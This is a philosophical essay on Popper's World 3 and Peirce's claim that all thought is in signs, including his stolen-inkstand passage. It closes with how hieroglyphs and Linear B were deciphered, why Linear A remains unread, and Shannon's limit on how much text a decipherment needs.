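Popper nevertheless argued that theories are real because they have effects. To avoid a quarrel about the word "real", he started from cases that nobody disputes. A baby takes as real whatever it can handle, drop or put into its mouth. Physicists have extended the word to things that are too big or too small to handle, and then to magnetic fields and X-rays, because these act on ordinary objects. Popper generalised from these cases that whatever can affect physical things, directly or indirectly, is real. He argued that scientific theories meet this test because people have used them to transform the physical world, and his main example was the part special relativity played in making the atom bomb.

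Popper's opponents can describe the same history without World 3, that is, without an abstract theory that exists apart from the papers and the people. The materialist will say that printed papers and processes in physicists' brains caused what happened. The dualist will say that the physicists' thinking did. Einstein thought of the equation, Paul Langevin seems to have been the first to see that it might explain the Sun's enormous energy output, and others thought about what it implied for the atomic nucleus. In late 1938, for instance, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used it to estimate the energy that a uranium nucleus releases when it splits.

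Popper answered the materialist that what mattered was the message the papers carried, not their physical features. A German paper and its English translation look different, but either could have led Meitner to the same calculation, whereas the same letters in random order would have led her to nothing. The materialist can reply that the arrangement of ink on a page is also physical, and that it affects trained brains as the shape of a key affects a lock. This seems enough to explain how the papers affect their readers. It is less clear how a materialist would explain why the German and English papers carry the same message. The obvious answer is that readers who understand them correctly draw the same conclusions from both, but this relies on the notion of correctness that gave the dualist trouble.

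Popper took the dualist's reply more seriously and agreed that theories act on physical things only through minds. But a person can misunderstand a theory, and someone who understands it better may point out the mistake. Even the theory's author may misunderstand it, as he says happened to Einstein. Popper concluded that there must be a theory in itself for people to be right or wrong about.

Mistakes show that there is a standard, but a standard need not be a cause. If a chess player moves a bishop straight up the board, the move is illegal even if neither player notices. If the opponent does notice, the opponent's protest is what makes the player take the move back. Popper could correctly say that the opponent protests because the move breaks the rules. The two sides disagree about whether this "because" gives a cause as well as a reason. Popper has good grounds for saying that we cannot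 explain the bomb, or a bridge, without mentioning the content of theories, but he has not shown that the content itself causes anything.

His view also has a drawback that he openly accepted. If theories act on minds, and minds act on matter, then the physical world is not causally closed, meaning that some physical events have causes outside it. Popper thought experience shows this constantly. He argued that human brains have hardly changed in the last hundred years, while our surroundings have changed beyond recognition, so the change must have begun in our theories. A materialist will answer that brains have changed in the relevant way, because people have learned different things. Popper himself describes memory traces as physical embodiments of what people have learned.

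In the lecture, Popper also argues from music. He says that some performances of Beethoven's Fifth are better than others, and that a marvellous one may have few admirers. He compares an audience to iron filings, which reveal a magnetic field but do not create it. He thinks the materialist and the dualist can only say that a good performance is one that people enjoy. The example would be a useful parallel for knowledge without a knower, because the merit of the performance would not depend on anyone recognising it. But a dualist who believes in objective merit can attribute it to the performance, an event in a concert hall, without needing an abstract symphony. Anyone who thinks merit is a matter of taste will reject the example altogether.

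### The missing knower

In *A Philosophical Inquiry into the Character of Material Artifacts*, Chakrabarty (2014) names Carr (1977), Currie (1978) and Cohen (1980) among the many critics of Popper's World 3, but thinks philosophers have overlooked how useful the theory is for understanding tools and machines. Rahman, Redmond and Clerbout, however, raise several objections to Popper's treatment of knowledge in *Objective Knowledge and the not Dispensability of Epistemic Subjects*.

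The phrase "knowledge without a knower" looks like a contradiction, because knowing is something that an agent does. Frege avoided the contradiction by separating truth from knowledge. He thought that truths do not depend on us and that some may be beyond our reach, but that there is knowledge only when somebody grasps a truth and asserts it. In his terms, it was already true in 1904 that E = mc², but nobody knew it. Popper calls contents of this sort "knowledge" once they follow from a theory, so he has to allow for objective knowledge that no one may ever be able to reach.

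Popper would say that his opponents have noticed only one of two ordinary senses of "knowledge". In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he points out that we speak of knowledge as contained in a book, stored in a library or taught in a university. People do speak this way, but usually about things that somebody once found out. This usage gives much less support to the idea that a library also contains every unnoticed consequence of its books.

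Popper's usage has one advantage. Logicians who study knowledge often assume that a person who knows something also knows everything that follows from it. No actual person does, since someone can know the axioms of geometry without knowing all the theorems. Popper avoids this problem because, in his account, the unseen consequences belong to the content and nobody has to know them.

Rahman and colleagues also ask where criticism is supposed to happen. Popper says that people improve theories by arguing about them, but there are no people in World 3, and he describes World 2 as the realm of the subjective. Rahman and colleagues propose using dialogical logic instead. In dialogical logic, a Proponent defends a thesis against an Opponent under fixed rules, and the thesis is logically valid if the Proponent has a strategy that wins whatever the Opponent does. Whether such a strategy exists does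 not depend on how well any particular person plays. A player they call Karl may lose through carelessness when a better player would have won. Objective knowledge would then be independent of Karl, but it would still involve the idea of a player.

This seems to preserve most of what Popper wanted. A winning strategy can exist before anyone has found it, and once someone has, others can check it. He might reply that a strategy nobody has found is the kind of autonomous object he was talking about. The two sides would then disagree about little except whether an undiscovered strategy counts as knowledge.

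### False theories and inconsistent ones

Another difficulty is that Popper counts false theories as knowledge. He calls both Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravitation objective knowledge, although they contradict each other and so cannot both be true. His definition even includes problems, which are not the kind of thing that can be true. *Popper's epistemology and world three* (Irzik, 1995) quotes him as saying that objective knowledge "consists of problems, theories, and arguments as such".

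Popper's answer follows from his view that science consists of conjectures. If we reserved the word "knowledge" for what is certainly true, we could never apply it to science. Scientists criticise their conjectures and look for ones that are nearer the truth, and they don't need to believe them to do so. This also answers Rahman and colleagues' complaint that a hypothesis not yet refuted looks very like the content of a belief. It may be just that, but a scientist can test it just as well without believing it.

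This is a reasonable way to talk about science, but it leaves no difference between knowledge and World 3 in the narrow sense. Astrology would count as knowledge, since it too has theories, problems and arguments. A defender might reserve "objective knowledge" for contents that have survived serious criticism. That would exclude most horoscopes, but also many of the contents that nobody has thought of, because nobody has criticised them. Popper cannot easily reply that these contents inherit their standing from the tested theory that implies them. A theory that implies a false statement is itself false, so it may still fail in its untested consequences. And since he rejected induction, he could not argue that success in past tests makes the remaining consequences likely.

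A sharper problem comes from his suggestion that we may take a theory's content to be the set of all its logical consequences. Suppose a theory implies both a statement A and its denial, not-A. Because it implies A, it also implies "A or B", for any statement B. But not-A rules out A, so the theory implies B. A contradictory theory therefore implies every statement. This is the principle of explosion, which Bartolo Alegre, a philosopher writing on the logic of science, gives as the reason inconsistency is unacceptable in classical logic.

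Frege published the first volume of his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* in 1893, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that its axioms lead to a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction. So if a theory's content is everything that follows from it, then for nine years Frege's book contained every statement its notation can express, including that there are infinitely many primes and that there are exactly six. Any other contradictory theory in the same notation would have the same content. And if World 3 contains every statement along with its denial, we learn nothing about a statement from the fact that it is there.

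The mathematician Ulf Persson raises a related question in a review of Popper's *Objective Knowledge*. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library of books containing every possible combination of letters, and Persson asks whether all knowledge already exists because such books are possible. Popper can reply that World 3 holds only what people have produced and what follows from it, not every possible string. This is a good answer to the library example, but it doesn't address Frege's book, because a person did produce that.

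Popper proved the principle of explosion in a 1940 essay on dialectic and used it to argue that scientists must never tolerate a contradiction, since a theory that implies everything conveys no information. That is a good reason to repair or abandon an inconsistent theory, but abandoned theories stay in World 3, so abandoning them does not make it any smaller. A weaker logic in which contradictions do not imply everything would avoid the problem, but Popper had looked into one and considered it too weak to be useful.

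The simplest solution is to give up the definition, which Popper offered only as something we "may even" adopt. A theory could instead be the set of statements its author put forward. Frege's book would then contain his axioms and theorems, but not the absurdities that follow from them. Likewise, E = mc² would follow from the 1905 theory of special relativity but would not be part of it until Einstein worked it out. This description is sensible, but it is close to the dualist's and takes away Popper's best example of knowledge that existed before anybody had it.

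### From contents to books

Even if all Popper's arguments for knowledge without a knower succeed, they do not show that there is knowledge in books. People easily confuse the two claims, and Popper encouraged this by calling books and journals typical World 3 objects. But two of his other doctrines imply that a book's contents are distinct from the book itself.

Popper held that some autonomous World 3 objects, in words that Grigoriev quotes, "have not yet taken up either World 1 shape or World 2 shape", so they are neither on paper nor in anyone's mind. One is the complete number sequence. Another is any theory, if we identify it with all its consequences, because there are infinitely many of these and a book has room for only a few. Popper added that a book remains in World 3 after its last copy is destroyed. If he is right about such objects, they are the purest examples of knowledge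 without a knower, and they do not reside in artifacts.

He also held that World 3 acts on matter only through minds. A plan for a harbour can lead to a harbour, but it is useless to people who cannot read it. He thought that even computers work out the consequences of a theory only because people have built and programmed them to. A book on a shelf may therefore embody a theory, but the theory has no effect until somebody understands it.

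Getting from World 3 to "knowledge is in books" requires a further premise about what gives a particular piece of paper its content. A scrap of paper marked "9.14" might record the time of high water, a height in feet or the price of lunch. If the scrap comes from a tide table, a reader can tell which from the column heading. But the heading means what it does only because of how English speakers use its words, not because of anything in the ink.

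It is even harder to say where the consequences of what a book says reside. Einstein's first paper on relativity does not state the equation E = mc², but a reader can derive it using the conservation of energy and some algebra. Whether the equation is "in" the paper depends on how much knowledge we allow the reader to bring. A physicist could derive a great deal from the paper, while someone who had never learned algebra could not understand even what is printed there.

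Popper said that tools and books belong to both World 1 and World 3. Chakrabarty argues that they do not belong to World 1 at all, because human design extends even to their materials. The wood and graphite in a pencil are not raw materials, since people selected, shaped and processed them. That is true, but Popper's World 1 includes all physical bodies, however they came about, and a pencil still falls when dropped and burns when lit, just as a twig does. If a book belonged only to World 3, it would also be hard to say what a library fire destroys.

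Conversely, a materialist who rejects World 3 altogether may still say that a tide table contains knowledge, meaning that its ink is arranged so that trained readers can find out when the tide will be high. Popper's thought experiments about destroyed libraries are about knowledge in this practical sense, because they concern what people could still do with the copies that remain. The theory of World 3 does not explain how marks on paper come to mean anything. In *Unended Quest*, Popper says only that books "somehow" carry a message.

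## What did Peirce mean by saying that all thought is in signs?

Popper left open the question of how a book carries a message, but Charles Peirce had an answer. He held that marks on paper have meaning in the same way thoughts do. Both are signs, and a sign has meaning because of the further signs that interpret it. This view treats writing and thinking as much more alike than Popper did. It is less clear whether Peirce believed that a writer's ink is part of the thinking or only that the thinking needs it.

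### Sign, object and interpretant

For Peirce, a sign stands for something, which he called its *object*, in some particular respect. It must also stand for that object *to* somebody. It does this by producing in that person's mind an *interpretant*, Peirce's term for a further sign of the same object.

One of Peirce's examples was a weathercock. Suppose a sailor sees the weathercock on the harbour church pointing east. The weathercock is the sign and the wind is its object. It stands for the wind in respect of direction, not strength or temperature. The sailor's thought, "The wind is in the east", is the interpretant.

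The sailor's thought is also a sign of the wind, so it can have its own interpretant. Knowing that the harbour mouth faces east, the sailor concludes that the wind will be against the boat on the way out. In this second round, the first thought is the sign, the wind is still the object, and the conclusion is the new interpretant. If the sailor says the conclusion aloud, the crew can interpret the words in a third round and decide to row. Peirce describes all three rounds in the same way, although the first sign was on a roof, the second in the sailor's head and the third in the air.

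In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), Peirce traced the same pattern within one person's thinking. In his example, someone thinks of Toussaint (presumably Toussaint Louverture, the leader of the Haitian Revolution) first as a black person, then as a man, then as a general. Each thought refers to Toussaint through the thought before it, as in "this man was a general." Peirce held that every thought is interpreted by a later one, except perhaps when death ends the series.

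A weathercock on an uninhabited island still turns with the wind, but nobody is there to read it. Peirce said that such things are signs only in the sense in which a flower that nobody sees is red, and so are not actually signs. The same is presumably true of an unread book.

Peirce later sorted signs by how they are connected to their objects. An *icon* resembles its object, as a chart resembles a coastline. An *index* is actually connected to its object, as a weathercock is to the wind that turns it. A *symbol* stands for its object because people will interpret it that way. The word "wind" is a symbol, since it does not look or sound like wind and the wind does not affect it.

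Most useful signs combine these kinds of sign. In a tide table, the figure 9.14 is a symbol, which a reader must know the numerals to understand. Its place on the page, beside a date and under a heading, works rather like an index, because it connects the figure with other signs and so with a particular tide. If the figure were torn out of the table, a reader could still read the number but couldn't tell which tide it referred to.

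### A meaning that is "something virtual"

The 1868 essay was the second of a pair directed against Descartes, who had made each person's own consciousness the test of certainty. Peirce denied that we can look directly into our minds. He thought we infer our own thoughts from outward facts, much as we infer other people's. Kato (2015), in *A Peircean revision of the theory of extended mind*, retells one of his examples. A small child hears that the stove is hot and denies it, then touches it and finds that it is. The child infers from this mistake that there is a self who was ignorant.

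The next step, as Skagestad sets it out in *Peirce's Semeiotic Model of the Mind* (2006), is that if we have to look for thought among outward facts, the only thought we will find is in signs, such as speech and writing. Skagestad calls this nearly a tautology, and by itself it shows only that all the thought we can detect is in signs. To conclude that all thought is in signs, Peirce added the premise that a thought nobody could know does not exist. Anyone who believes in unknowable thoughts will reject this premise. Peirce's claim about introspection faces a separate objection from those who think we know our own pains simply by having them. He made some concession to them in a letter to his editor, William Harris, where he wrote that he was not saying we are ignorant of our states of mind.

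His argument about meaning relies less on these premises. At a single instant, the sailor's thought about the wind, considered on its own, is a feeling of some kind, perhaps a mental picture of the weathercock or the sound of some silent words. Nothing in the picture makes it a thought about the wind rather than about the church roof. It does not contain the sailor's later thought about the harbour mouth either, because an event cannot literally contain a later one. The two thoughts are connected only because the first leads the sailor to the second. Peirce concluded that a thought's meaning lies in how later thoughts may connect with it, and is "altogether something virtual".

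Peirce was using "virtual" in an old sense that he later defined for a dictionary. As Skagestad quotes the entry, a virtual X is something that is not an X but has the "efficiency" of one. One example in the entry is Edmund Burke's doctrine of virtual representation, under which people who can't vote still have someone in Parliament who is supposedly as good as a representative. So a thought has virtual meaning because it has the power to lead to other thoughts.

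Peirce anticipated the objection that if a thought has no meaning at any one instant, it can never have any. He replied that by the same reasoning, nothing could move. A moving body exactly fills its space at each instant and has no room to move, but it does move, because it is in different places at different times. Similarly, meaning is a relation between thoughts at different times.

In drafts from about 1873, Peirce applied this to belief. He wrote that he had always believed prussic acid was a poison, but had not been thinking about it all that time. To believe it was to have a habit, so that if the idea of drinking the acid came up, the idea of poison would follow. Knowing French is similar, since nobody who knows the language has all its words in mind at once.

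If each thought gets its meaning from the next, the regress may seem to leave every thought without meaning. Yet even if the sailor died immediately after thinking that the wind is in the east, the thought surely meant something. Peirce can agree, provided that its meaning depends on how the sailor *would* have interpreted it and not on what the sailor actually went on to think. In his later work, he also allowed a series of interpretations to end in a habit of acting, such as a readiness to row when the wind is against the boat.

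Dispositions also raise a difficulty, because people can be disposed to make mistakes. A sailor who always confuses east with west has a habit of interpretation, but a bad one. Peirce's standard of correctness was the opinion that people would settle on if they investigated for long enough. This standard lets him call the sailor wrong, but it also makes the correct meaning of a private thought depend on what a community of inquirers would say.

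None of this yet shows that anyone needs paper, because signs can be silent words or mental images, and Peirce thought that much everyday reasoning uses them. In a passage in the *Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce* (1994), he describes someone who wonders whether they would still want an expensive thing if they could easily afford it. To find out, they make "a sort of skeleton diagram" of themselves in imagination and consider what being rich would change. So a person could accept that all thought is in signs and still reject the dependence claim. To establish that claim, Peirce also needs the premise that some thinking uses signs people cannot manage in their heads.

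### The stolen inkstand

The passage usually quoted for this premise comes from *Minute Logic* (1902), a book Peirce never finished. In it he attacks psychologists who identified the mind with consciousness and assigned its powers to parts of the brain. He imagines a psychologist who cuts out a lobe of Peirce's brain, finds that Peirce can no longer express himself, and announces that his faculty of language was in that lobe. "No doubt it was", Peirce answers. But if the psychologist had stolen his inkstand instead, Peirce could not have continued his discussion until he got another. "Yea, the very thoughts would not come to me." So his faculty of discussion "is equally localized in my inkstand".

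Peirce says that without ink he would not have had his thoughts, not just that he could not have written them down. Skagestad takes him to mean that some thoughts occur to a person only while writing, for example because they depend on a train of thought too long to hold in mind.

This is believable as a report of how Peirce worked. *Mon cerveau est localisé dans mon encrier* (Meyer-Krahmer, 2013) describes the roughly 100,000 manuscript pages he left, which are full of graphs, curves and doodles. In the notebook he carried for ideas about logic, he often drew the graphs first and then fitted his comments around them. In 1909 he wrote, "I do not think I ever reflect in words: I employ visual diagrams". Still, a man who always thinks on paper may not know how well he could manage without it. Milton was blind when he composed *Paradise Lost*, and he dictated it. Without ink, Peirce might have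 learned to do something similar, though probably not with graphs.

The conclusion about location is harder to interpret. On a strong reading, Peirce means that his faculty of discussion is literally in both the brain and the inkstand, which would be a version of the extension claim. On a weak reading, he means only that the faculty needs both.

Peirce's argument supports only the weak reading, since thinking also needs oxygen, which nobody counts as part of the mind. One might therefore suspect that he was joking to show that the psychologist's reasoning is bad. If that reasoning puts language in a lobe of the brain, it also puts discussion in an inkstand, which is absurd.

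The next few sentences, which people quote less often, make it unlikely that Peirce was joking. He says that he is using "location" in a sense that allows a thing to be in two places at once, and that the inkstand and the lobe "have the same general relation to the functions of the mind". So he did accept the conclusion, but only in a weak sense of "location". He had written in 1890 that a thing may be said to be wherever it acts. If that is all he meant, then saying that the faculty is in the inkstand means little more than that the inkstand has a part in the discussion.

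Peirce makes similar claims elsewhere in the chapter. In an alternative draft, he says that it would be nearer the truth to put language in the tongue than in a lobe of the brain, though he adds that this is not really true either. Later he claims that the brain "has no radically peculiar relation to mind". His evidence is that people often recover after losing part of it. A man who has to learn to write with his other hand, using another part of his brain, may write badly, but his handwriting keeps its old peculiarities. Likewise, the theft of the inkstand would turn Peirce from a student who worked sixteen hours a day into "an ardent devotee of amusement", but only for a time.

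Peirce was writing about a faculty, and he thought the brain was only one of the things it used. He meant more than that thinking needs ink, but he did not mean that his mind was in the inkstand the way the ink was. He put the brain and the inkstand on the same level mainly by giving the brain a smaller role than the psychologists did. Meyer-Krahmer, in a work whose title means "My brain is located in my inkstand", reads the passage as anticipating the extension claim, but Peirce did not go that far.

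The inkstand is also a slightly odd example for a theory of signs, because it carries no signs, unlike the written pages. Losing the last week's pages might have interrupted Peirce's thinking more than losing the ink. He made a better case for signs on paper when he wrote about mathematics.

### An experiment on a triangle

In drafts for his essay *Prolegomena to an Apology for Pragmaticism* (1906), Peirce recalls that a general once asked him why anyone needs a diagram of a thought when the thought itself is present. He wishes he had asked why generals use maps when the country is right there. Even a general who knew every detail of the ground, he argues, would want a map to stick pins in, to track changing positions. According to Peirce, the advantage of diagrams is that one can make "exact experiments" on them and watch for unintended changes.

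The proof that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees shows what Peirce meant. The triangle has corners A, B and C, with angles α, β and γ.

1. Draw a line through C parallel to the side AB.
2. This line makes an angle with the side CA that is equal to α, because a line crossing two parallels makes equal alternate angles. For the same reason, it makes an angle with the side CB that is equal to β.
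3. These two angles lie on either side of γ, and the three together make up a straight line. So α + γ + β = 180°.

The statement of the theorem refers only to the three sides and the angles between them. A student could study these for hours and not see why the angles must add up to 180°, but the added line makes the reason obvious.

Peirce called a deduction *theorematic* if it requires some such addition, and *corollarial* if it requires only what the premises already mention or what we have to introduce to explain the conclusion. For instance, once we have the theorem, it is a corollary that the two smaller angles of a right-angled triangle add up to 90°, because we can subtract 90 from 180 without drawing anything.

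Peirce's general might object that a chemist experiments on the very substance in question, whereas a diagram has no real connection with what it represents. Peirce replied that the chemist does not care about the particular sample, and may throw it away afterwards. The chemist is investigating a molecular structure, which every sample of the substance shares. In the same way, the mathematician is investigating a form of relation, and the diagram has that very form. Peirce's example was the equation for a lens,

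1/F₁ + 1/F₂ = 1/F₀

where F₁ and F₂ are the distances from the lens to an object and to its image, and F₀ is the focal length. Under the rules of algebra, the letters have the same relation to one another as the distances have. Equations are therefore diagrams too, and rearranging one counts as an experiment.

So the drawing need not be accurate. If we measured the angles of a rough triangle with a protractor, we might get 177°, but this would not count against the theorem, because the proof uses no measurements. Meyer-Krahmer notes that Peirce seldom used a ruler, even for geometry. The proof depends on comparing the diagram before and after a change that the rules permit for every triangle. The rules do not come from the paper, though. On a globe, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and the other two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles,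 which add up to 270°. The proof fails there because the "straight" lines on a globe are great circles, which always meet, so no parallel can be drawn.

Skagestad reports that the logician Jaakko Hintikka later made Peirce's distinction more exact by defining a theorematic deduction as one that increases the number of layers of quantifiers (expressions such as "every" and "some"). Roughly, each extra layer allows the reasoner to consider one more object in relation to the others, as the parallel line does. Skagestad links this to a theorem that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently. They showed that no procedure can determine, for every statement in the logic of relations, whether it has a proof. There is therefore no general way to calculate beforehand how many additions a proof will need. Skagestad also takes the theorem to show that no algorithm can generate proofs in this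 logic. That is a little too strong, because a machine could list every possible proof in order of length and would eventually reach a proof of any statement that has one.

A practised reader can do the triangle proof with closed eyes, so the proof does not show that theorematic deduction requires paper. But Peirce noticed a relevant difference between seeing and imagining. In a passage Kato quotes, he says we can alter what we imagine by mental effort alone, whereas we have to move our muscles to alter what we perceive. A line on paper therefore stays where it is while the geometer thinks about something else, and an imagined line may not. This hardly matters for one extra line, but it would for thirty. In 1913 Peirce wrote that "reasoning is dependent on graphical signs", and that he did not believe anyone could get very deeply into a large subject without using space to arrange things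 in. If we take this as a claim about large subjects, it supplies the premise that the doctrine of signs lacked. The resulting dependence claim is practical, because how much a person can hold in imagination varies with memory and training.

### Does knowledge need a mind?

Skagestad compares Peirce's theory with Popper's remark that a thing is a book because of its "possibility or potentiality of being understood". Popper added that nobody ever has to actually understand it. Peirce makes much the same point with his comparison to the unseen flower, since an unread book is a sign to the extent that somebody could read it. Neither Peirce nor Popper thought that knowledge consists of conscious experiences.

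Unlike Popper, Peirce did not need World 3, because he held that the content of a sentence lies in how it would lead people to think and act. This resembles the dualist's reply to Popper about E = mc², and Peirce too has to explain what makes an interpretation correct. He again appeals to the opinion that inquirers would finally settle on, which does not depend on what any actual group of people believes.

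Popper and Peirce also meant different things by "mind". For Popper it meant World 2, but Peirce thought that consciousness is merely feeling, and that the mind is whatever works towards ends by interpreting signs. He wrote that a living author's thoughts are more truly in any printed copy of the book than in the author's brain. So Peirce could say that knowledge requires a mind without saying that anyone has to be conscious of it.

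Suppose a tide table lies in a locked drawer. Popper would say that it embodies objective knowledge. On Peirce's account, the table can give a reader beliefs but has none itself, because a belief is a habit and the table does not do anything. So far they differ mostly in vocabulary, but they really disagree about cases where no reader is possible. Popper allowed for objective knowledge that nobody may ever be able to reach. Peirce held that we have no conception of anything absolutely unknowable, so he could accept knowledge that nobody happens to have, but not knowledge that nobody could have. Peirce therefore supports only a limited version of the independence claim.

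### Inside, outside and the word "thought"

Fabbrichesi argues in *Peirce, Mead, and the Theory of Extended Mind* that Peirce would have objected to how the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers framed their 1998 extension claim, although the inkstand can make Peirce look like an early ally. Fabbrichesi finds two Cartesian assumptions in their framing: that the mind starts somewhere inside, and that a person and a notebook are separate before they are joined. Peirce started instead from habits, which are neither inner nor outer. On this reading of Peirce, all that matters is that Otto, who reads the museum's address in his notebook, and someone who remembers the address both walk to the museum.

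Aydin argues along similar lines in *The artifactual mind* (2013) that the mind takes shape through its tools, rather than being an inner core that already has its goals and then picks up tools to achieve them. Peirce's notebook fits this description quite well, if he often found out what he thought about a graph only after he had drawn it.

Some of Peirce's remarks support both writers. He said that the external universe and the inner world are "merely vicinities with no real boundary line between them". But he kept using the distinction, writing that every sane person lives in both an outer and an inner world and tells them apart by muscular effort. A boundary can shift and still separate two different things. Fabbrichesi's point about Otto is also open to question on Peirce's own principles, because Peirce judged ideas by their practical consequences, and notebooks and memories differ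 in practice. For example, a thief can take a notebook, as Peirce's story of the inkstand should remind us.

In the published version of the 1906 essay, Peirce went much further and wrote that thought is not necessarily connected with a brain, and that it appears in the work of bees and crystals and throughout the physical world. Kato develops this idea into what he calls semiotic monism, the view that everything is a semiosis, or process of interpreting signs.

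The obvious objection is that Peirce uses "thought" so broadly that the word no longer distinguishes anything. If there is thought in a crystal, finding it in an inkstand does not set the inkstand apart, and the theory gives us no reason to treat a library differently from a gravel pit.

Peirce had a test that could exclude the gravel pit. He held that a sign's action involves three things and cannot be broken down into actions between pairs. When the sailor reads the weathercock, the three are the weathercock, the wind and the sailor's thought, whereas a wave knocking over a post involves only the wave and the post. Bees may pass the test, because they respond to one another's signals. But it is hard to see how crystals could, since each molecule settles into place under the forces that its neighbours exert on it, pair by pair. The test therefore probably conflicts with Peirce's claim that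 thought appears in the work of crystals.

Peirce used "reasoning" more narrowly than "thought". He wrote that reasoning proper begins when a person is aware that one judgement has led to another, and can therefore ask whether it should have. Kato adds that Peirce regarded self-control, the ability to reform one's own habits, as essential to a rational mind. Crystals, inkstands and books lack this ability, so in this narrower sense the ink and paper Peirce reasoned with did not themselves reason.

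## How much knowledge survives when only the artifacts are left?

In *Objective Knowledge*, Popper supported his case for knowledge without a knower with two thought experiments. In the first, we lose all our machines and tools and everything we have learned, including how to use them, but libraries and our ability to learn from them survive. Popper thought that after much suffering "our world may get going again". In the second, we lose the libraries too, so our ability to learn from books is useless. He expected that civilisation would then not return for many millennia.

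The two cases differ only in whether the libraries survive, so if Popper is right about the outcomes, the libraries account for the difference. Nobody can run the experiment, and "many millennia" is a guess, but people who had to rediscover calculus and antibiotics would surely take longer to recover than people who could look them up.

Popper did not consider a catastrophe that spares the libraries but leaves nobody able to learn from them. Its survivors would do no better than those without libraries, so by the same reasoning that makes libraries essential, readers are essential too. People have to learn to read, and a catastrophe that destroyed all learning would also destroy their knowledge of language, the alphabet and numerals. For Popper's first case to work, the survivors must have kept this knowledge in their heads.

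The contrast therefore supports the dependence claim for a whole civilisation. It gives little support to the independence claim, because someone who rejects World 3 would predict the same outcomes.

### A book with no readers

Popper also imagined that humanity dies out and civilised successors later find a few of our books. Manjari Chakrabarty recounts this case in a chapter of Pirtle, Tomblin and Madhavan's *Engineering and Philosophy*. Popper was convinced that the successors might decipher the books. He thought they would still be books as long as somebody could understand them.

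But what somebody could understand from an artifact depends on what else they have. Suppose the successors find a slip of paper marked XQFVB. The sender shifted each letter of a five-letter word along the alphabet by a different random amount, then burned the list of shifts. One possible list decodes the slip as TIDES and another as BREAD. Every five-letter word fits equally well, so the successors can't recover the message from the slip alone, however clever they are. They could understand it if they had the right list, but a wrong list could also give them a readable message that nobody sent.

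Popper must therefore mean a reader who interprets the marks as the writer did. The history of ancient scripts shows that whether later people can learn to do this depends on what survives besides the marks.

### Hieroglyphs and Linear B

The last known hieroglyphic inscription dates from AD 394, and for most of the next fourteen centuries nobody could read the script. The Rosetta Stone, which French soldiers found in 1799, carries the same decree in hieroglyphs, in a later Egyptian script and in Greek. Jean-François Champollion matched the signs inside an oval ring with the name Ptolemy in the Greek text. On an obelisk from Philae he found what he took to be Cleopatra's name, and the signs for L, O and P appeared in the expected places in both names.

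But these were Greek names, and the signs might have worked differently in Egyptian words. In 1822 Champollion studied a ring from a much older monument, which began with a picture of the sun and ended with two signs for S. In Coptic, a late form of Egyptian that the country's Christians had preserved in their liturgy, the word for sun is *re*. He read the name as Ramesses. So he relied on Coptic as well as the Greek translation.

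Adkins (2026) writes in *Cracking the code* that every decipherment of an ancient language has needed an anchor, usually a bilingual text or a known relative of the language. Linear B, the script on the clay tablets that Arthur Evans began to excavate at Knossos in 1900, had no bilingual text. Its anchor turned out to be Greek, but nobody knew this at the start.

Alice Kober, a professor at Brooklyn College, and then the architect Michael Ventris looked for patterns in how Linear B signs changed from word to word. Most of the signs stand for a consonant plus a vowel. If Latin were written in such a script without its final consonants, *dominus* (master) and *domini* (of the master) would become do-mi-nu and do-mi-ni, while *amicus* (friend) and *amici* (of the friend) would become a-mi-cu and a-mi-ci. A reader who knew no Latin could guess that the last signs of do-mi-nu and do-mi-ni share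 a consonant, because they end two forms of one word. The last signs of do-mi-nu and a-mi-cu probably share a vowel, because the words seem to have the same grammatical ending. From many such comparisons, Ventris built a grid in which signs in the same row shared a consonant and signs in the same column shared a vowel. He could do much of this without knowing what any sign sounded like.

With a grid like this, correctly guessing the sounds of a few signs settles the sounds of many others. Ventris tried reading some words as the names of Cretan towns, such as a-mi-ni-so for Amnisos and ko-no-so for Knossos. These guesses fit each other, since both words end in the same sign, and they fit the grid, which already had the signs for *ni* and *no* in one row. When he put the resulting sounds into other words, many could be read as Greek.

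Ventris announced his decipherment of Linear B on BBC radio on 1 July 1952, as Judson recounts in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*. The following year, the archaeologist Carl Blegen tested Ventris's sound values on a tablet from Pylos that Ventris had not used, which has pictures of vessels next to the words. Beside tripod cauldrons Blegen read *ti-ri-po-de*, and beside jars with four handles, three handles and none, he read words that fit the Greek for "four-eared", "three-eared" and "earless". Wrong values are unlikely to have produced these matches by luck.

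According to Judson, the values of nearly one-sixth of the signs are still uncertain or unknown, often because the surviving tablets contain so few examples of them.

### Linear A

Linear A is an older Cretan script, in use from about 1900 to 1450 BC. It was still undeciphered in early December 2026, according to Leman Altuntaş (2026) on the archaeology news site Arkeonews. In June of that year, AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026) reported that Tom Di Mino, a self-taught engineer, had read it as an extinct Semitic language, and that specialists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim. The article's writer knows Di Mino socially.

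Scholars can pronounce a good part of Linear A because Linear B took over many of its signs. *The Wor(l)ds of Linear A* (Salgarella and Petrakis, 2025) cites a recent study that finds grounds for giving 32 signs similar sounds in both scripts. Scholars also know what some of the tablets are about. One, for example, records amounts of wine against six names, followed by the word *ku-ro* and a final number. Most scholars take *ku-ro* to mean "total", since the last number on tablets like this is usually close to the sum of the others. Addition works the same way in any language, so scholars can infer the word's likely meaning without understanding the language.

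Few other words have an anchor of this kind, and little text survives. Languagehat's *Longest Known Linear A Inscription* describes the longest known example, which is on an ivory object from Knossos and has only about 119 signs. In Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023), the archaeologist Elizabeth Barber argues that nobody can prove or disprove a proposed decipherment without a minimum amount of text, which depends on the type of script. She says the surviving Linear A texts barely reach that minimum if they record a known language, and fall short of it if the language is unrelated to any we know.

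The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out a comparable limit for ciphers in 1949. The number of letters that a solver needs is roughly

U = H/D

where H is the information needed to specify the key, in bits, and D is the language's redundancy, the number of bits per letter by which its regularities narrow down the text. If a cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout an English message, there are 26! possible keys, so H is about 88 bits. English has a D of about 3.2, which makes U about 28 letters. In a shorter message, several keys may give sensible English. With the five-letter slip, each new letter brings a new random shift, which adds 4.7 bits to the key and only 3.2 bits of help, so even a very long message would be unreadable.

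Shannon's calculation assumes that the solver knows the message is in English. The language of Linear A is unknown, so scholars have to work out its regularities from the same small stock of texts they are trying to decipher.

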